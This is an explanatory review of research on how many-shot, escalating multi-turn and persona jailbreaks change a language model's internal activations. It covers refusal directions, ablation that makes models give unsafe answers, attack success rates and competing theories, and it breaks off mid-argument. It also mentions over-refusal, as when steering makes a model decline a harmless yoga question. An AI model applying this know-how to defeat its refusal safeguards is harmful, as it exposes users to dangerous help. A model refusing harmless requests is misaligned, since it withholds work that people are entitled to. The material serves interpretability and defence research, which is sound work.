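# How many-shot, multi-turn and persona jailbreaks change a language model's internal state

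## Refusal, long contexts and the three kinds of attack

Companies train chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or harassment. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it learned to refuse. Some jailbreaks append a string of near-gibberish found by a search algorithm. Others are ordinary text, and three families of these rely on the context they put around the request. Many-shot jailbreaks use a long run of example dialogues, multi-turn jailbreaks use a conversation that escalates a little with each turn, and persona jailbreaks give the model a character to play.

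None of the three attacks changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The difference between a refusal and a harmful answer must therefore arise in what the model computes while it processes the prompt, and anyone who has the weights can record and compare those computations. Companies don't release the weights of their leading models, so nearly all the measurements come from open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot check whether the leading commercial systems work the same way.

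### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user sees separate messages, but software joins them into this sequence using a chat template. The template inserts role tokens, which are special tokens that mark which parts come from the system, the user or the assistant. Apart from the wording itself, the model has only these tokens to tell one speaker from another. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) lists the role tokens for Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Each model has one marker that opens a turn and names the role, and another that closes the turn. Gemma 2 has no slot for a system message.

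At every layer the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, the token's activation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied, the vector has 4,096 entries. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$:

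$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP, a small network, then works on each position separately. The subscript $1{:}i$ matters most for jailbreaks. It means that attention at token $i$ draws only on tokens 1 to $i$. A request at the end of a long prompt can therefore have quite different activations from the same request on its own, because of the text before it. Text that follows the request doesn't change the activations at the request's own tokens. It can only affect later positions, including the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its reply.

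### Directions, probes and steering

People can't interpret 4,096 numbers by eye, so researchers look for directions, which are vectors along which a single property varies. They usually find a direction by computing a difference of means. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at the same layer and token position, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

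Suppose an activation had only two entries. Two harmful requests give (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5). Two harmless requests give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). The direction is the difference between the means, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). We score a new prompt by multiplying each entry of its activation by the matching entry of the unit vector and adding the results, so an activation of (2, 4) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. The harmful mean scores 6.4 and the harmless mean 1.4.

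A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. The simplest one here would set its threshold halfway between the two means, at 3.9, and classify the new prompt as harmful. Real probes are often small neural networks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes classified tokens from unseen single-turn examples with an accuracy above 99%. Such a score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

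Steering addresses that gap by changing the activations while the model runs. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless activation (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which matches one of the harmful activations. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the direction plays some causal part in refusal. Ablation instead removes a direction. The activation (5, 5) scores 7, so ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The harmless activation (2, 1) ends up at the same point, so later layers would process the two identically.

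Here, "drift" means a change in where activations lie along a direction as context accumulates. For example, a request has drifted if it scores 7 alone and 3 after fifty example dialogues. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Refusal as a direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues used the difference of means to find a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, and kept the candidate direction that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Without intervention the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and position made them refuse less often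 and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

The method became standard. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows it with 450 prompts of each kind, and the replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The claim that a single direction mediates refusal has held up less well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety, missing capability and unclear instructions, and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that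 can each mediate refusal, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026).

Arditi and colleagues also studied one gibberish suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix suppressed the refusal direction at the last token, and the attention heads that normally write to that direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. The researchers warned that "refusal direction" was a functional label. The vector might equally represent harm or danger, because they found it by comparing harmful prompts, which the model refuses, with harmless ones, which it answers, and that comparison can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

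### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where the model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, such as a question about how to "strangle" stock options. They compared activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template has closed the user's turn and, in two of the models, opened the assistant's. The model can attend to the entire instruction at both positions.

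At the last instruction token, the model's internal states for harmful requests that it answered lay close to those for harmful requests that it refused. At the last template token, they lay close to those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it refused lay close to answered harmless requests at the first position and to refused harmful requests at the second. The first position therefore groups requests by harmfulness, and the second by whether the model is about to refuse. Consistent with this, deleting the template tokens after the instruction, with the request unchanged, lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3. Not all later work uses the last template token as the second position. Husieva and Alvarez use the end-of-turn token, which comes slightly earlier in Llama 3 and Qwen.

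A difference of means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Steering harmless requests along either direction can produce refusals (up to 94% and 100% respectively on Llama 3, though the harmfulness direction was much weaker on the other two models). Zhao and colleagues separated the directions' roles by appending a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. A model that registers harm should then give the agreeable answer. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence of separate roles than any clustering, because the two interventions pull the output in opposite directions.

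They then measured three kinds of single-turn jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates mostly lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well. Fine-tuning a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance made it accept harmful requests but left harmfulness at the instruction token almost unchanged. This result counts against any theory that likens a jailbreak to fine-tuning and also expects the harm signal to vanish.

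*HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and reports the same structure in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also finds the separation in a reasoning model, GPT-OSS, where the cosine between the two directions is 0.16. In that paper's panel of four models, refusal depends on harmfulness in two, on broad moral content in another, and on something between the two in the last.

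*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of the instruction's last token explained the scores along the harmfulness direction. A score taken at that token may partly reflect which word or punctuation mark ends the request. The steering results do not depend on such scores alone, so the separation still holds, but a rise or fall in "harmfulness" between two prompts with different endings is suspect. Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It comes from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and all their jailbreaks were single prompts.

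### Three kinds of attack

A many-shot jailbreak is a single prompt that places many invented dialogues, called shots, before the real request. In each shot, an assistant complies with a harmful request. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes tests with up to 256 shots. The model still refuses after a handful of shots but complies after a large number, and the success rate grows along a power law. The attack became possible as context windows, the amount of text a model can take in, grew larger. The accompanying paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), reports that they expanded from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a behaviour from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

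An escalation jailbreak starts with harmless questions and builds up to a harmful one over several turns. In Crescendo, the attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues analysed, the user keeps referring back to the model's own earlier answers and moves towards the goal in small steps. Husieva and Alvarez add ActorAttack, which approaches the goal through a network of fictional actors, and X-Teaming, in which cooperating AI agents plan and then conduct the conversation.

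A persona jailbreak asks the model to act as a character who would comply. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on a sample of 1,100 pairs, each made up of a character prompt and a harmful question. The models gave harmful responses in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the question.

All three kinds of attack aim to make a model answer a request it refuses when asked on its own. In a many-shot or persona attack, the final question has the same wording with and without the context. In a Crescendo conversation, which is an escalation attack, the last turn may be an innocent-looking follow-up, and the request the model refuses on its own is the attacker's objective stated plainly. Comparisons of activations with and without the context are therefore cleaner for many-shot and persona attacks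 than for escalation.

### Six views and where they part

Researchers have proposed six explanations, and several could be true at once. One is that the model treats the examples as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, so each harmful answer makes another more likely; *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) gives a recent version. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, argue that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning and shift the activations much as training on them would. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that an escalating conversation makes the harmful answer look harmless, because the activations of the answer's tokens end up nearer to those of benign text. Husieva and Alvarez argue that the model represents the harm, and does so more distinctly as the conversation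 continues, but that this signal is only weakly aligned with refusal. Lu and colleagues propose that the model stops acting as the assistant, a shift they track along a direction they call the Assistant Axis. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of models that screen text for unsafe content, suggests that attention spreads too thinly over a long input to pick out the few words that matter.

The papers disagree most clearly about whether the harm signal fades. This may be partly because they measure it at different tokens. Chen and colleagues use the final token of the prompt, Bullwinkel and colleagues use the tokens of the answer, and Husieva and Alvarez use the last token of the attacker's message. If harmfulness and refusal are represented at different token positions, all three groups could be right about the positions they measured. Whether they are also depends on whether a direction found in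 short prompts keeps its meaning in a long conversation.

Studies also disagree on whether it matters who appears to have written the earlier turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues merged a whole conversation into one user message and saw almost no change in their probe's readings, whereas the same merger generally weakened the harm signal that Husieva and Alvarez measured. Another dispute is over the roles of content and length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) traces the weakness to how models process long contexts. A related question is why larger models are often easier to jailbreak with many shots. The last dispute is about timing. Chen and colleagues see a steady drift from 1 to 16 shots, but because a model either refuses or answers, a smooth internal change could still produce an abrupt change in its output.

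## First view: the model treats the examples as evidence

During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers, and predicting the next word well depends on inferring which kind wrote the text. According to the first view, a many-shot jailbreak exploits this inference. Safety training makes a writer who refuses harmful requests far more likely at first than one who complies. Each example in which the assistant complies is evidence for the compliant writer. With enough examples, this evidence outweighs the initial bias, and the model answers the final request as the compliant writer would.

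This view borrows its terms from Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with a prior (how probable each hypothesis seems before any data) and updates it to a posterior according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data. Anthropic cites a theoretical result that predates the attack. Wolf and colleagues showed in 2023 that if a language model performs Bayesian inference over its context, then for any behaviour the model is capable of, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it.

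### A power law in the number of examples

Anthropic's researchers shuffled the example dialogues and varied their number. They tested 2023 versions of Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. They also tested Claude 2.0 on requests for help with misuse, and on innocent questions that a jailbroken model answers with insults. On requests involving deception, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 0.4% of the time after 4 examples, 5.9% after 16, 36.7% after 64 and 72.7% after 205. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 examples were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful answers.

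A success rate near zero can hide a real change, so the researchers also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers. The average negative log-probability, which falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets the starting height, $\alpha$ the speed of the fall and $K$ the floor. Suppose $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. With one example, the value is 8, which is a probability of 0.03%. With 16 examples it is 2 (14%), with 64 it is 1 (37%) and with 256 it is 0.5 (61%). Every fourfold increase in examples halves the value, so the probability goes from negligible to likely without a sudden jump at any particular number of examples.

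The researchers then tested the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 on six ordinary question-answering benchmarks, including trivia, logic and common sense. Performance on these harmless tasks also followed power laws. The researchers took this as some evidence that the jailbreak uses the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general. If so, blocking it without damaging a useful ability could be hard. The evidence is limited because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

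Anthropic's own appendix derives a power law without Bayesian inference, using a toy model that does not compare hypotheses about the speaker. A single attention head spreads its attention evenly over the last token of every example and averages the vectors it retrieves there. As the number of examples $n$ grows, this average approaches a fixed vector, and its variance shrinks as $1/n$. Later layers convert the average into a probability of compliance. The gap between the expected probability and its limit also shrinks as $1/n$, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers left it to future work to test whether real models do anything like this.

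### From Bayes' rule to an equation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the view into an equation with four fitted numbers. Let $c$ be the hypothesis that the speaker has a certain persona, $c'$ the hypothesis that the speaker doesn't, and $x$ the prompt. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

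The left side is the log posterior odds. A value of 0 means the two hypotheses are equally likely, +2 means a probability of about 88% for $c$, and −2 means about 12%. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, $b$, which is negative for a persona that safety training suppresses. The second term is the evidence from the prompt.

To calculate the evidence, they assume that a hypothesis's log-likelihood falls by a fixed amount for each answer in the prompt that conflicts with it. In a many-shot prompt, all $N$ answers fit $c$ and conflict with $c'$, so the evidence for $c$ should grow in proportion to $N$.

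Earlier measurements, including Anthropic's, show slower learning than that. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the model's loss on the $n$th example, above its floor, is $A n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Added up over $N$ examples, this comes to approximately

$$\frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

and they use this total as the evidence. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as many examples give twice the evidence. This step comes from observation rather than from Bayes' rule. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives no reason for the hundredth to count for less than the first.

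The last step brings in steering. Bigelow and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, each present to some degree, and that the log odds of a concept rise in a straight line with the amount of its direction present. Adding $m$ copies of the direction then raises the log odds by $a \cdot m$, where $a$ depends on the direction's length. The increase is the same for every prompt, so they describe steering as a change to the prior. The full equation is

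$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a \cdot m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without examples or steering, the probability of the persona is 0.25%. Sixteen examples add 4 to the log odds and raise it to 12%. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would raise the probability from 0.25% to only 1.8% without examples, but from 12% to 50% after sixteen. Steering that barely changes the probability on a short prompt can therefore change it a lot on a long one, even though it adds the same amount to the log odds.

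### Tests on persona questions

The researchers tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question asks whether a given statement is something the model would say. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model can't score well by agreeing more often.

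They tested 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, at each of 29 steering strengths, which gives 725 combinations for each model and question set. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 randomly chosen sequences of examples. They then fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ with some steering strengths left out, and predicted the results at those strengths. The correlation between the predictions and the model's behaviour, averaged over the five question sets, was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The predicted number of examples at which the persona takes over was also close to the actual number.

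The equation also fit well outside these sets, with a correlation of 0.98 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to learn a scrambled set of labels for financial news. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models readily claim anyway, such as an interest in science.

These are good results for an equation with four parameters, but the test was weaker than the correlations suggest. The researchers held out steering strengths but not numbers of examples, so they didn't test whether the equation can predict the effect of a longer prompt from shorter ones. Its predictions for longer prompts also disagree with Anthropic's power law. If the log odds keep rising as $N^{1-\alpha}$, the negative log-probability eventually falls faster than any power of $N$, whereas Anthropic's yes/no results had settled into power laws over a similar range of examples.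 This disagreement barely affects a correlation between probabilities, because 99% and 99.9% are almost the same on that scale.

The questions are also quite different from a jailbreak. A model that denies holding a psychopathic opinion isn't refusing a request, and a one-word answer is far simpler than a page of instructions. Anthropic's figures suggest that these differences matter. Claude 2.0 adopted the malevolent answers almost completely, but even with 205 examples it produced harmful text for only 39% to 73% of misuse requests, depending on the category. Examples from one category sometimes didn't work for another. Dialogues about discrimination, for instance, didn't lead the model to answer requests about deception. An account based on evidence can explain this, because a speaker who makes discriminatory remarks might not help with fraud. But the account then needs more than two hypotheses,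 and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled only a persona and its absence.

### Safety training as a change of prior

If the view is right, safety training could work in two ways. It could lower the prior on the compliant speaker, or it could damage the model's knowledge of how such a speaker talks. Only the second would stop a sufficiently long prompt. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to distinguish between them by deriving a curve for in-context learning from Bayes' rule and fitting it to models before and after training. With two hypotheses, their curve implies log posterior odds of

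$$\log \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + \kappa n \log \frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities that each hypothesis gives to an example, and $\kappa$ is a fitted measure of how much the model learns from each one.

They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned version, using three sets of persona questions and a many-shot dataset they built from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The instruction-tuned version had a lower fitted prior on the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples its posterior rose to the same ceiling as the base version's. This fits Anthropic's finding that further safety training changed the starting point of the power law but not its slope.

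Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on text from five simple random generators, then trained them further to favour one generator. Small amounts of fine-tuning on that generator's text mainly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, also changed the model's knowledge of every generator, including the favoured one. So whether safety training leaves a model's knowledge intact may depend on the method and the amount, and the Llama comparison covers only one company's safety training.

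The fitted priors also mean little if the Bayesian curve is wrong, and the fits can't establish that it's right. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.168 for a plain power law, 0.164 for a power law with an extra parameter and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve did have the lowest error on the small models when the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest. They conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning, but say they haven't proven that the models learn this way.

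The two Bayesian accounts disagree about how evidence adds up. In Arora and colleagues' formula, every example adds the same amount to the log odds, but in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, each adds less than the one before. Both describe averaged behaviour well, so a close fit only weakly supports either rule.

### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model sees 50 coin flips and predicts the next one. It then generates more flips, reading each as it goes. These flips contain no new information about the coin, so the model's average prediction over many runs must stay the same, although it may change in any single run. If the average changes, the model is learning from flips it generated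 itself.

Falck and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. With 25 invented flips, most of the models passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common with 100 flips. Most models also failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on simulated patient records written in ordinary language. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. All their tasks were small and artificial, and the models are now several generations old.

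Newer results are mostly similar. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave evidence to seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters over several turns. Larger models accumulated the evidence better, but their updates only occasionally matched the correct posterior.

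How much this matters depends on how strictly one takes the view. Wolf and colleagues' result assumes Bayesian inference, so it can't guarantee that a long enough prompt will succeed against a model that departs from it. The looser claim, that compliant examples push the model towards a compliant speaker and against a starting bias, doesn't require exact Bayesian updates. Bigelow and colleagues defend something close to this. They note that their equation fits averages better than individual responses, and compare this with findings that people reason poorly individually but well in aggregate. The comparison is reasonable, but averaging over 100 random sequences also hides any effect of example order, which is where a strict Bayesian account is easiest to refute.

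### From behaviour to activations

Even a perfect fit to a model's answers wouldn't show how its layers produce them. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar curve to models learning a graph's hidden structure from their prompt, and examines whether they are accumulating evidence about that structure or just copying recent tokens. The same question applies to a many-shot jailbreak, where the prompt is full of compliant answers to copy.

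The steering results are the best evidence that the view describes something inside the model, because steering changes the activations directly. Over a moderate range, the effects of examples and steering on the log odds added. This result is more informative because the correct answers were balanced between "Yes" and "No", so a direction that only encouraged "Yes" would have helped on half the statements and hurt on the other half. However, a language model's last step computes the log odds between two words as a linear function of its final activation, so any two influences that add in that activation will also add in the log odds, whether or not the model represents beliefs about who is speaking.

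Steering also worked less generally than the equation implies. It had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini. Those models may represent the persona differently, or the method may have found a poor direction for them. In the three main models, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, such as layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B. Very strong steering pushed the answers back to chance, even after many examples.

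One exploratory result counts against the simplest picture, in which examples and steering move activations along one fixed direction. Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the psychopathy direction in Llama 3.1 8B with examples already in the prompt. A single example made its cosine similarity to the original direction drop suddenly. When they scaled the new directions to the original length, steering along them had a weaker effect, which the researchers found counter-intuitive and could not explain.

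## Second view: the examples act like temporary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of example answers, adjusting the weights so that those answers become more likely. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can undo a model's safety training. According to the second view, a many-shot jailbreak does this temporarily, because reading N harmful examples changes the activations as N steps of training on them would, even though the weights stay the same. This view is about how the model's layers turn the examples into a different answer, while the first is about what the model infers from them.

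Chen and colleagues make the strong claim that a model under a many-shot attack is "structurally isomorphic" to one that an attacker has fine-tuned on the same examples, and they use this to explain why longer attacks work better. Their argument combines a measurement of activations with algebra largely from an earlier paper.

### The drift from 1 to 16 examples

Chen and colleagues placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They plotted these activations on a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They chose the plane using harmful and harmless prompts without context, so that it separates the two kinds. With one example, the activations lay in the harmful region, and with 16 they formed a distinct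 cluster on the harmless side. The clusters for 2, 4 and 8 examples lay between these two in order.

Chen and colleagues conclude that each example adds a small, consistent displacement. The plot supports the order of the clusters better than it supports an equal displacement per example. The number of examples doubles from one cluster to the next, so if the clusters were evenly spaced, each new example would move the activation less than the one before.

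The meaning of the harmless side of the plot is also unclear. Activations at the last token of the prompt mainly reflect refusal, and Zhao and colleagues warn that jailbreaks may resemble harmless prompts there only because the model accepts both. The drift may therefore show refusal weakening while the model still represents the prompt as harmful.

Reaching the harmless side doesn't guarantee an answer either. On Qwen, 16 examples moved the activations for the fixed request entirely to that side. Yet with 32 examples, the attack succeeded on only 39.5% of HarmBench requests in the paper's main results and 22% in its test of longer prompts. The plot follows only one request, so it doesn't contradict these success rates, but many requests may reach the harmless side without the model complying.

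The most important gap is that the plot contains no fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues call the fine-tuning hypothetical, and they didn't train a model on the examples to see where its activations would go. The first view also predicts an ordered drift, and harmless filler might produce one too if length alone weakens refusal. The case for fine-tuning in particular therefore depends on the algebra.

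### Context as a change to the weights

The algebra comes from *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), which considers one transformer block, in which an attention layer passes its output to an MLP. Let $x$ be the token at which the model makes its prediction, $C$ the context before it, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. At that token, the attention layer outputs $A(x)$ without the context and $A(C,x)$ with it. Let $\Delta A = A(C,x) - A(x)$.

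With the context present, the MLP's first step computes $W A(C,x)$. Dherin and colleagues look for a change to the weights, $\Delta W$, that would give the same result without the context:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x)$$

Subtracting $W A(x)$ from both sides leaves

$$\Delta W\,A(x) = W\,\Delta A$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

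$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\,\Delta A)\,A(x)^{\mathsf T}}{|A(x)|^2}$$

Multiplying both sides by $A(x)$ verifies the formula. On the right-hand side, $A(x)^{\mathsf T}A(x)$ equals $|A(x)|^2$ and cancels the denominator, which leaves $W\,\Delta A$. The matrix has rank one because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. It acts only on the part of an input that lies along $A(x)$, so the outputs for inputs at right angles to $A(x)$ don't change.

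For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let $A(x) = (1, 0)$ and $A(C,x) = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $\Delta A = (-0.4, 0.8)$ and $|A(x)|^2 = 1$, so

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

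The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), exactly as the context did. It leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

Real transformer blocks also add the attention output directly to the block's output, bypassing the MLP. To account for this, Dherin and colleagues add $\Delta A$ to the MLP's final bias, much as steering adds a vector to an activation. They also extend the result to a stack of blocks and test it on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression (predicting numbers from example pairs that follow a straight-line rule). The outputs with the context matched those with the altered weights to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every token position and to the arrangement of layers in standard transformers, but also tests it only on linear regression.

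Dherin and colleagues call the update $\Delta W$ "implicit" because the model never computes it. The update is part of a different calculation that would give the same output.

### Is the change a gradient step?

Fine-tuning computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the example answers a low probability. It then finds the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. A many-shot jailbreak would be equivalent to harmful fine-tuning only if $\Delta W$ matched a step that lowers the loss on the harmful answers.

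The identity doesn't establish this, because it holds for any context. A cake recipe or a hundred examples of refusal would also give a rank-one $\Delta W$. The identity also holds for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, and for recurrent networks, an older design that learns poorly from examples in its input. It therefore can't explain why harmful examples in particular lead to harmful answers.

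Dherin and colleagues show that the updates can be written as gradient descent. For each token, they define a loss whose gradient step equals the change in $\Delta W$ when that token joins the context. But they point out that this is possible for any sequence of additions to a matrix. Given any step $G$ and step size $h$, the loss $-\mathrm{trace}(G^{\mathsf T}W)/h$ has a gradient of $-G/h$, so one step of gradient descent adds $G$. This loss is constructed from an update that is already known, whereas fine-tuning starts with a loss and computes the update from it. Each step here also corresponds to a single token, including tokens in the questions, while the training that Chen and colleagues describe takes its gradients from whole answers.

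The evidence for real gradient descent is better in simple settings. Dherin and colleagues show that with a simplified form of attention and specially chosen weights, the implicit update equals one step of gradient descent on the prediction error across all the examples. They also compared the implicit updates of a transformer trained on linear regression with real fine-tuning on the same examples. The two reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. So a transformer can learn from context in a way that resembles training. Neither result shows whether a chat model does this with harmful dialogues.

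Another difference is that $\Delta W$ depends on the request. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all requests, but the formula for $\Delta W$ contains $A(x)$. Suppose a second request has $A(x') = (0, 1)$ and the same context changes it to (0.8, 0.6). The matrix from the earlier example leaves (0, 1) where it was, so the second request needs its own update:

$$\Delta W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

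Adding both updates to $W$ would reproduce the context's effect on these two requests, but in general no single matrix does so for every request. Innocenti and Achour's extension also gives each token position in a prompt its own update.

A fixed update might still approximate the context's effect. Dherin and colleagues calculated the single matrix that best reproduced a context's effect on a sample of queries, using a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. As they increased the sample from 1 query to 100, the matrix's accuracy on new queries improved and approached that of the model with the full context. If the same were true of harmful examples in a chat model, the comparison with fine-tuning would be much stronger.

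### Does the formula explain growth with more examples?

Chen and colleagues get from the identity to harmful fine-tuning through an approximation. Let $Z(x)$ be the activation for the request, $\theta$ the weights, $L_i$ the loss on the $i$th harmful answer and $\eta$ the step size. Their formula for the change in the activation is

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

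Here $\nabla_\theta L_i$ is the gradient of the loss on one answer, and $\nabla_\theta Z(x)$ is how the activation responds to small changes in the weights. The formula correctly describes how an activation changes after a small training step. However, Chen and colleagues define the activation in context as the activation after such a step and then expand that definition, so they assume the equivalence they claim to prove. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they say that the analysis relies on an approximation that doesn't capture every detail of the architecture.

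The formula also has trouble explaining why the cluster of activations moves as examples are added. It divides by $N$, so it averages the effects of the examples. If each example alone would move the activation 0.1 towards the harmless side, the average is 0.1 with one example and still 0.1 with 16. More examples would make the average less variable but wouldn't move the centre of the cluster, which did move in Chen and colleagues' plot.

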